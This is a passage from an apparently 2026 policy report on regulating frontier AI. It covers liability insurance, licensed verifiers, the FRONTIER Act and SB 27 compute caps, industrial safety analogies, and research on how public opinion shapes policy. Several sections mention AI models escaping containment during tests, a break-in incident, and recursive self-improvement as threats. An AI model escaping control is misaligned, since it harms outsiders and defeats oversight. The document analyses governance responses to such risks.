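However, agencies enforce what the government of the day cares about. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and to make suppliers that broke those terms pay for removing their models. The same kind of clause could cover containment. Such a clause would bind only companies that want the contract, and an agency that depends on one of the few frontier models may hesitate to cancel its contract.

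### Insurance

Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, or charge it more. They have a direct interest in checking compliance, since they pay when something goes wrong. Some new firms are trying this with AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for instance, wrote a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for businesses whose agents pass an audit against it.

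Many established insurers have instead moved away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. If the developer in the invented case had a $300 million policy, its insurer would pay that much and have no stake in the remaining $1.7 billion.

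### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark propose a market for regulation. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate. They published the first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), well before ChatGPT's release. The proposed market works in four steps.

1. The government decides on an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
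2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each company has to hire one of them and can switch to another. The private regulators compete on cost and convenience, but all must achieve the same outcome.
4. The government audits the results and revokes the licences of private regulators that fall short.

The main attraction of private regulators is speed. They could pay for scarce engineers and would profit from inventing better tests, whereas a government agency has little reason to risk trying new ones. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. That advantage disappears for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them.

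Having so few customers also threatens the verifiers' independence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. If six developers divided their business equally among three verifiers, each verifier would get half its income from each of its two clients and would be reluctant to displease either. Even nonprofits face a similar problem. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and puts the computing bill at $400,000.

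Measuring the outcome is harder still, because a government can count car accidents but not the pandemics that a model did not cause. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would let an expert group judge whether a verifier's work "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe. This is sensible, but it means licensing verifiers by their methods, because there are no measured results. Those methods are also weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

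SB 813 is the first step towards such a market in California. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Time horizons would grow about 20-fold between the governor's signature and that deadline if the latest rate continued. A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Hiring a verifier is voluntary, and the statute creates no liability for failing to meet a standard. Illinois law already requires annual audits, while Virginia has only commissioned recommendations on how to license auditors.

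A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes much further. It would require any company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a federally licensed verifier. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

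- The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities made an earlier favourable finding invalid.
- The Commerce Department would have to revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Few rules anywhere respond so directly to the pacing problem.
- A developer that refused to hire a verifier or denied it access could pay up to $1 million a day. Later regulations would determine when a developer had to carry out the verifier's recommendations.
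- If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. In the invented case, a verifier that had approved the developer's containment would owe the outside company nothing, though it could lose its licence unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. The protection is understandable, since no small research group could survive a $2 billion claim. But Hadfield and Clark list a similar protection among the reasons credit ratings failed before 2008.

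The House had not acted on any such bill by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Boilers, electrical goods and reactors

The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is the classic case of a private standard that worked. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon wrote boiler rules, other states began to write different ones, and manufacturers wanted a single code. ASME completed one in 1915. States and cities then adopted it into law, and insurance inspectors checked many of the boilers.

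By about 1910, boilers were exploding in North America 1,300 to 1,400 times a year. In the ten years to 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed roughly 13 people a year in the places that reported accidents. Better steel and the switch to electric motors account for part of that improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much the ASME boiler code contributed. It also matters that a state had made boiler safety compulsory before ASME wrote the code.

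Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Retailers, building inspectors and insurers came to expect its mark, although no general federal law required it. This arrangement can move quickly, as it did with hoverboards (self-balancing scooters). Between December 2015 and mid-February 2016, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 hoverboard fires, which had caused more than $2 million of damage. UL had new tests ready in early February. The commission then warned that it might seize or recall boards that did not meet them, and a recall in July covered about half a million boards. UL wrote the tests within months, but importers took them seriously because of the commission.

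The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest match to frontier AI, because nuclear power also has few companies, complicated technology and rare but terrible accidents. American electricity companies created INPO nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its teams inspect and grade every plant, then share the grade privately with the company's chief executive and the chief executives of the other companies. A company with a bad grade can also pay more for insurance.

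INPO's members tracked whether they were improving by counting unplanned automatic shutdowns rather than waiting for meltdowns. These shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% of the maximum to 88%. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also tightened its rules and deregulation gave owners a stronger reason to keep plants running.

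INPO could not oversee plant safety alone. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The company replaced its senior managers only after the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. Peer inspection can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

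### Aircraft and credit ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

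Delegation alone doesn't convincingly explain the crashes, because the FAA had delegated certification for decades while flying became much safer. Hadfield and Clark blame "grossly underfunded and inadequate" oversight, which government inspectors had warned about before the crashes. Even after the FAA estimated, following the first crash, that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, it kept the aircraft flying until after the second.

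Credit rating agencies had even less supervision. Banking regulations used their ratings in place of a regulator's own judgement of how safe an investment was. But the companies selling the investments chose and paid the agencies, and nobody with an interest in accurate ratings could dismiss them. The agencies were also largely free from liability for their mistakes, and Hadfield and Clark point out that no formal government oversight made up for this. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

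### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The five cases suggest four conditions under which a private standard can take the place of a statute. The sample is small and hand-picked, so this pattern is only a guide.

| Case | Failures are visible | Losses fall on someone who can demand compliance | Someone can exclude violators | A regulator stands behind the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
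| Boilers | Yes | Insurers and factory owners | Yes, inspectors | Yes, the states |
| Electrical goods | Usually | Fire insurers and retailers | Yes, retailers and inspectors | Yes |
| Reactors | Yes, through minor faults | Other operators, through shared insurance | Yes, the NRC | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Not before the first crash | Airlines and passengers, who relied on the FAA | Yes, but the FAA acted late | Yes, but a weak one |
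| Mortgage ratings | Not until borrowers defaulted | Investors, who did not hire the agencies | No | Barely |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Often outsiders with no contract | Rarely | In Europe; only partly in the US |

Visibility is the easiest of these to improve in frontier AI. Catastrophes may be too rare to learn from, but models escape from tests fairly often, and a count of escapes could serve the same purpose as INPO's count of shutdowns. California's SB 53 does not cover most escapes. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it hurt no one. That requirement would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

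Losses are a harder problem with AI because they can fall on outsiders. When a boiler exploded, it usually destroyed its owner's factory, so the owner wanted a safe one. An escaped model can harm a company that never bought anything from the developer and so had no chance to demand a standard. That company can sue, but the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Hand later suggested that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

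Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so a reasonable developer would buy it. But if the developer has only $10 billion and would go bankrupt in the disaster, the safeguard saves it an expected $10 million, half of what it costs. A developer that cares only about its own money won't buy it. Insurance doesn't solve this problem if the policy covers only a few hundred million dollars.

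Excluding a developer that violates a standard is possible but difficult. Cloud companies could refuse to host a careless developer's models, but some of them are also its investors. Business customers could leave, but they have few alternatives and often can't tell which developer is careless. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can block access to the model. In Europe the AI Office can order a model off the market, while in the US the strongest equivalent is a clause in a bill that hasn't become law.

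The nuclear industry had the same problem with losses, and Congress dealt with it in 1957 by passing the Price-Anderson Act. The Act now requires each American nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in how well the others run their plants, which is much of why INPO's grades matter.

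Six frontier developers would have to pledge about $2.7 billion each to match that fund, which looks affordable for companies that spend more than $10 billion on AI in three years. A fund of that size would compensate victims of a cyberattack much better than victims of a pandemic. Creating it would need an act of Congress, since a developer that considers itself safer than its rivals has little reason to pay for their accidents voluntarily.

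## Rules that update themselves and rules that slow development

A government can limit how much AI capability grows before a rule takes effect by shortening the rule's delay or by lengthening the time that capability takes to double. Halving the delay or doubling the doubling time would each reduce 100-fold growth to tenfold. Legislators have plenty of experience with speeding up rules, but serious bills to slow the technology itself appeared only in the autumn of 2026.

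### Changing a rule without rewriting the law

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, a regulation that it adopts alone within limits set in the original law. It consults national experts and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A change therefore takes about four to seven months from the first public draft. The Commission can use this power only for thresholds and the benchmarks that supplement them, not to create a new duty such as reporting near misses.

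A quick procedure helps little unless someone decides to use it, and by August 2026 the Commission had not used this one to change the threshold.

California's SB 53 has a weaker update mechanism. It tells the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass as a bill. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A new definition will usually take effect at least twelve months after the recommendation. If the technology changes just after a review, the new definition may take effect up to two years after it is needed.

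Regular review also doesn't guarantee that regulators will agree on whether to raise or lower a threshold. The Commission's advisers recommended raising Europe's from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. AB 1, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would lower the state's from 10^26 to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. One would have helped with the Delaney Clause, which Congress left in place for decades after the science had changed. But renewal can become a formality. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent a few months later. A useful law can also expire by accident. In September 2025, a widely supported US law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed during a budget dispute, and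 Congress took six weeks to revive it.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known one in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied in the first year, and a typical trial lasted about six months. Utah's 2024 AI law lets the state relax rules for a company for twelve months and extend that period once. The AI Act provides for national sandboxes, in which a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines but remains liable for any damage.

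Sandboxes work best when a regulator wants to know whether an old rule makes sense for a new product, such as a medical chatbot. They are less useful for frontier models, because there are few rules to relax, and a trial of one product gives regulators little information about the many other things a general-purpose model can do.

### Duties that start with a test result

A law can also attach a duty to a test result, so that the law doesn't need amending when a new model appears. Company safety frameworks already work like this. OpenAI took only a few weeks in August 2026 to go from early evidence about Astra to a finding that triggered stronger safeguards.

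AB 1 would put a similar mechanism into statute. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The listed threats include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Evaluators assigned by the state would oversee developers, and the California Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release.

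The Delaney Clause was also a triggered duty, but it became too strict. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces of carcinogens, it banned more additives that posed almost no risk. An outdated AI test can instead be too lenient and let a dangerous model pass. A triggered duty therefore needs an agency that can replace the test.

### Agency rulemaking and China's four months

Legislatures often give an agency a broad mandate and let it write the detailed rules. In the United States the agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and justify the final text. The Government Accountability Office studied sixteen federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen.

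An agency can sometimes issue a rule without first taking public comments, but the rule may not last. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and model weights and gave companies 120 days to comply. In May, two days before most of the system was due to take effect, the next administration announced that it would rescind it.

Some senators want to give the federal government a broad mandate over AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

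China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. It issued the final text with six other agencies on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The regulator could move this fast because existing laws on cybersecurity and data gave it the authority.

The comment period was about as long as the Commission's usual four weeks. The regulator saved time mainly afterwards, because it did not have to answer the comments and Chinese courts cannot annul a ministerial rule of this kind. The consultation still changed the rule. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final text calls for effective measures to improve the data and drops the three-month deadline.

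These changes were improvements, but they also show the drawbacks of moving quickly. Companies spent three months preparing for one set of rules and then had 33 days to prepare for another, which the regulator called "interim". The measures were also vague. A standards body did not publish detailed tests until February 2024, ten months after the draft, so companies had to comply for half a year without them. The final text also exempts models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so it would not cover an accident during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

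The table compares the tools. Its last column shows how much the time horizon of frontier models would grow if it doubled every 3.6 months, the latest rate.

| Tool | Period counted | Months | Growth meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU delegated act | Public draft to taking effect | 4–7 | 2- to 4-fold |
| California's yearly review | Need for a change to amended law | 12–24 | 10- to 100-fold |
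| Sunset clause of two to five years | Start of the law to expiry | 24–60 | 100- to 100,000-fold |
| Sandbox | One trial | 6–12 | 3- to 10-fold |
| US agency rule | Start of work to final rule | 12–48, sometimes far longer | 10- to 10,000-fold |
| China's 2023 measures | Public draft to taking effect | 4 | 2-fold |
| Duty triggered by a test | Test to duty, once the law exists | About 1 | 1.2-fold |

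### What limits a fast regulator

Even when an agency acts quickly, courts can undo its work. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, US federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose Congress gave an agency power over "frontier models" in 2027, and two years later the agency applied its rules to a group of small models that work together. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have won in court if its reading of the law was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. When the Supreme Court heard the case that overturned *Chevron*, Justice Elena Kagan used a hypothetical AI statute as her example and doubted that judges were competent to fill its gaps.

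Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still avoid this problem by expressly letting the agency define "frontier model" in the statute. Judges then check only that the agency stays within its authority and reasons properly. A broad mandate for AI therefore has to state which terms the agency may redefine. The ruling interprets a federal law, so it does not control how California's courts review the state's own agencies.

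A shortage of expertise is harder to fix through the wording of a law. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. An agency without such staff may revise its rules often and still get them wrong. Frequent revision also makes it harder for companies to plan, because they commit money to data centres years before they know what the rules will allow them to do there.

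### Two bills to slow development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026).

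Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress.

California's legislators have moved quickly. In September 2026, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. In November, the review recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Another package introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

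Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. SB 27 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker expects it to apply to five companies. The bill would impose two limits from 1 April 2027.

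- A company could spend only a certain percentage of its computing power on frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
- After a company last changed a model's weights, it would have to wait for a set period before using that model to automate its own research. In the meantime it could train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security.

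Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, and from July 2027 it could slow development in other ways. It could therefore update the rule without going back to the legislature.

Legislators have not yet filled in the percentage or the waiting period. The session begins in earnest on 4 January, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The April date would be as fast as China's measures, but it would require a two-thirds vote in both houses because California laws normally take effect the following January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the draft Great American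 AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, could conflict with some of California's proposals, according to Newsweek.

### The cap in numbers

Suppose a company has a million identical chips and uses 64% of them for frontier research, the share in an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). If California set the cap at 20%, the company might divide its chips like this.

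| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier research and development | 640,000 | 200,000 |
| Serving customers | 210,000 | 570,000 |
| Safety research and safeguards | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Research would lose more than two thirds of its chips. It would probably slow by a smaller fraction, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first.

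The cap limits a share, so the company could do more research whenever it bought more chips. With 3.2 million chips, 20% would again be 640,000. If its stock of chips grew by a factor of g each year, research would regain its old computing power after

ln(0.64 / cap) / ln(g) years

With fourfold growth, that is about ten months for a 20% cap and just over twelve for a 15% cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI improves itself) by a year.

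A fixed percentage therefore delays research once and then lets it grow as fast as before. To hold the company at 200,000 research chips, the Office of Emergency Services would have to lower the cap from 20% to 14%, 10%, 7% and then 5% over a year. SB 27 would cause a lasting slowdown, rather than a single delay, only if the office kept lowering the cap at the quarterly reviews.

The waiting period instead delays a company's own use of its new models. If it lasted three months and the company finished a model on 1 June, customers could use the model at once, but the company's researchers would have to wait until 1 September. As measured by TasteVal, models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles about every three months, so the researchers would be working with a model roughly half as efficient at this as the one customers had. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026),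 elifland and romeo argue that a cap slows progress immediately while a waiting period has long-term advantages, and they would combine the two.

The waiting period would also give the company a reason to leave small faults unfixed. If the company found a flaw in August and retrained the model to fix it, the three months would start again.

### The case for slowing down

Slower development would help every other rule in proportion to how slow that rule is. If the time horizon's doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the horizon would grow about threefold instead of tenfold over the course of a law that took twelve months. For a law that took 63 months, as the AI Act did, it would grow about 430-fold instead of 185,000-fold.

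Some of the people building frontier models want this extra time. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

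Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Leicht argues that halting development and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing means choosing a speed that institutions can handle. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice, though SB 27 at least contains a specific mechanism that critics can challenge.

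### Objections and replies

Lorica doubts that anyone can define self-improvement clearly enough to ban it. A coding agent that tidies up a training program improves AI a little, and one that designs and selects experiments improves it more, with no obvious line between them. This is a serious problem for the moratorium and for Casar's narrower ban. SB 27 mostly avoids it by limiting all frontier research, whether people or AI systems do it. But that leads to disputes over what counts as frontier research, since a company can train on its customers' conversations, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

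Accounting for computing power matters because a regulator cannot see what a chip is doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research requires audited reports of computing power. Even a waiting period is easy to evade if a company can run the new model on unmonitored chips. SB 27 would require independent checks of the monthly reports only from October 2028, eighteen months after the limits begin. At the latest rate, the time horizon would grow 32-fold in those eighteen months.

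Lifland and colleagues also found a large loophole. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits, and a new model below that threshold may outperform an older, larger one. Model B from the discussion of the AI Act would be exempt, so a company could use it for research on the day it finished training. Legislators could remove the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, and require audits from the start. Without both changes, SB 27 would probably slow honest companies more than careless ones.

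The objection about rivals abroad is harder to answer by redrafting the rules. Amodei supports a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that matters more than a lead of a few months. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling or stealing them, so slower American progress would slow China as well.

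Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but the best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind the frontier, and a 20% cap would set American research back ten months. Chinese companies would catch up unless they depend heavily on American models, and nobody has measured how much they do. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland concedes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. On this view, SB 27 mainly provides time to negotiate that agreement.

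Slower progress also delays the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A cap would leave existing models available, and the invented company would have almost three times as many chips for its customers, but cures that need better models would come later.

About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, delaying it by a year would, as a rough estimate, lead to 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by more than 0.075 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million, it would have to lower the probability by more than 60 points, which no one-year delay is likely to do. The case for a general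 slowdown therefore depends mainly on the largest disasters, and on whether governments and companies would use the extra year to make them less likely.

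## When public opinion changes policy: the evidence across issues

Most binding rules need a legislature to pass them, and legislators depend on voters. Political scientists use "policy responsiveness" to mean how much policy changes when public opinion changes. The evidence, most of it American, suggests that policy tends to follow opinion, especially on issues people care about, but often slowly, and that many popular proposals never become law.

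### How researchers measure responsiveness

Researchers most often study the link between public opinion and policy by comparing what people in different states or districts want with what their representatives do, according to *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012). Others track opinion and policy over time, or ask whose preferences best predict the outcome when groups disagree.

| Method | What it can show | Why it may mislead about cause |
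| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching opinion to policy at one time | Whether places that want a policy more are likelier to have it | The policy may have shaped opinion, or local culture may have shaped both |
| Tracking change over time | Whether policy moves after opinion does | A news event or a campaign by politicians may have moved both |
| Comparing groups | Whose preferences predict policy best | The groups may agree so often that nobody can separate their influence |

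Policy can respond to opinion and still not give the majority what it wants. Suppose support for a law ranges from 55% in one state to 75% in another, and the chance of having the law rises from 10% to 45% over the same range. Policy responds to opinion in this example, but even the state with 75% support will probably not have the law.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips studied 39 policies across all 50 American states, on subjects such as abortion, health care and education. National polls include few people from small states, so they estimated each state's opinion by combining poll answers with census data. States where more people wanted a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

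Experiments give the best evidence on whether public opinion causes legislators to change their votes. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and sent the results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators in their study. The legislators who were sent the results were more likely to vote the way their districts wanted. Kalla and Porter (2021) had less success when they offered 2,346 American legislators a website showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. Public opinion can therefore change how legislators vote, but they often don't know what their constituents think.

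### Opinion and policy over time

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) examined American polls from 1935 to 1979 and found 357 cases where opinion on a policy had shifted by at least six percentage points. Policy then moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in most of the rest. When policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and about 90% of the time when opinion had shifted by 20 points or more.

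Page and Shapiro checked whether opinion or policy moved first and concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion. Burstein reviewed 30 studies in 2003 and found that opinion had a measurable effect in about three quarters of the tests, even when researchers took interest groups into account. In 2006, Burstein argued that such estimates were too high because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news, where politicians have the most reason to listen. Many of the proposals that come before Congress have never been the subject of a poll.

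In *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), which follows the American states from the 1930s onwards, Caughey and Warshaw find that public opinion moves state policy only slightly in any one year, but that the small changes accumulate over decades. A study that tracks policy for only a year or two will therefore miss much of the effect of opinion. Still, this gradual change may be too slow for a public that wants quick action.

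### The public as a thermostat

People also react to what governments do. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public asks for more policy when there is too little and stops asking once there is enough. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it wants. From one year to the next,

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

so demand for more rises when people's preferences rise and falls when the government acts.

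Wlezien tested this on American spending from 1977 to 1991. Pollsters regularly asked whether the government was spending too much or too little on defence, and net support was the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". They didn't ask what level of spending people preferred (P*), so Wlezien used dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy. Each 1% rise in defence appropriations, after inflation, lowered net support for more spending by 2.7 points. If feelings about the Soviet Union and appropriations stayed the same, net support rose by 11.5 points a year. Appropriations therefore had to grow by about 4.3% a year (11.5 / 2.7) to keep net support steady.

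The public reacted much less to social spending. A 1% rise in total spending on five social programmes lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and welfare was the only individual programme where people reacted reliably to spending. Wlezien suggests that people hear less about those budgets. The defence result is based on only 15 yearly observations, though it held when the two years with the largest increases were left out.

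A second equation covers the government's side:

ΔP = a + b × R + c × G

Here R is what the public wanted the year before, G is the party in power, and b is positive if policy responds to opinion. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found that policy responded to opinion and opinion responded to policy in the United States, Britain and Canada, though the results differed by issue and country.

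The thermostatic effect makes polls harder to interpret. Falling demand for action may mean people have lost interest or the government has done what they asked. A law that attracts headlines but achieves little might also reduce the pressure for a better one, although Wlezien did not test this. The model also does not fit every issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply it to issues that divide the parties, but argue that opinion on cultural change follows long trends as society's values shift.

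### Whose opinion counts

Policy could match average opinion merely because it follows the opinions of richer people, who usually want the same things. Gilens and Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 poll questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed federal policies. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among "affluent" people at the 90th income percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

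Middle-income opinion predicted policy well on its own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put it in one model with affluent opinion and interest-group positions, its coefficient fell to 0.03, while theirs were 0.76 and 0.56. Raising support among the affluent from 20% to 80% increased a proposal's chance of adoption from 18% to 45%. The same rise among average citizens left it at about 30%. Many newspapers reported that the study showed America was an oligarchy.

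Other researchers soon found problems with the method. The raw opinions of the two income groups correlate at 0.94, which makes it very hard for a statistical model to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) created artificial data in which middle-income people had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method still estimated that middle-income people had essentially no influence.

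Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on 89.6% of policy proposals. They disagreed on 185, of which the affluent got their way on 98 and middle-income people on 87, a difference that could easily be chance. The affluent did have an advantage in getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only they favoured and 26% of those that only middle-income people favoured. Some of the victories of the affluent moved policy to the left, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

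Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the middle class and the affluent differ in their support for policies, policy ends up about where the middle class would want it. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those outcomes could still matter a great deal if they included large tax changes.

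The latest reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), concerns Gilens's earlier practice of studying only proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns divides these proposals into those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. But the government adopted proposals from the first set more often overall, and the poor by definition liked those less. Combining the two sets therefore hid the link between the poor's opinions and policy, an example of Simpson's paradox.

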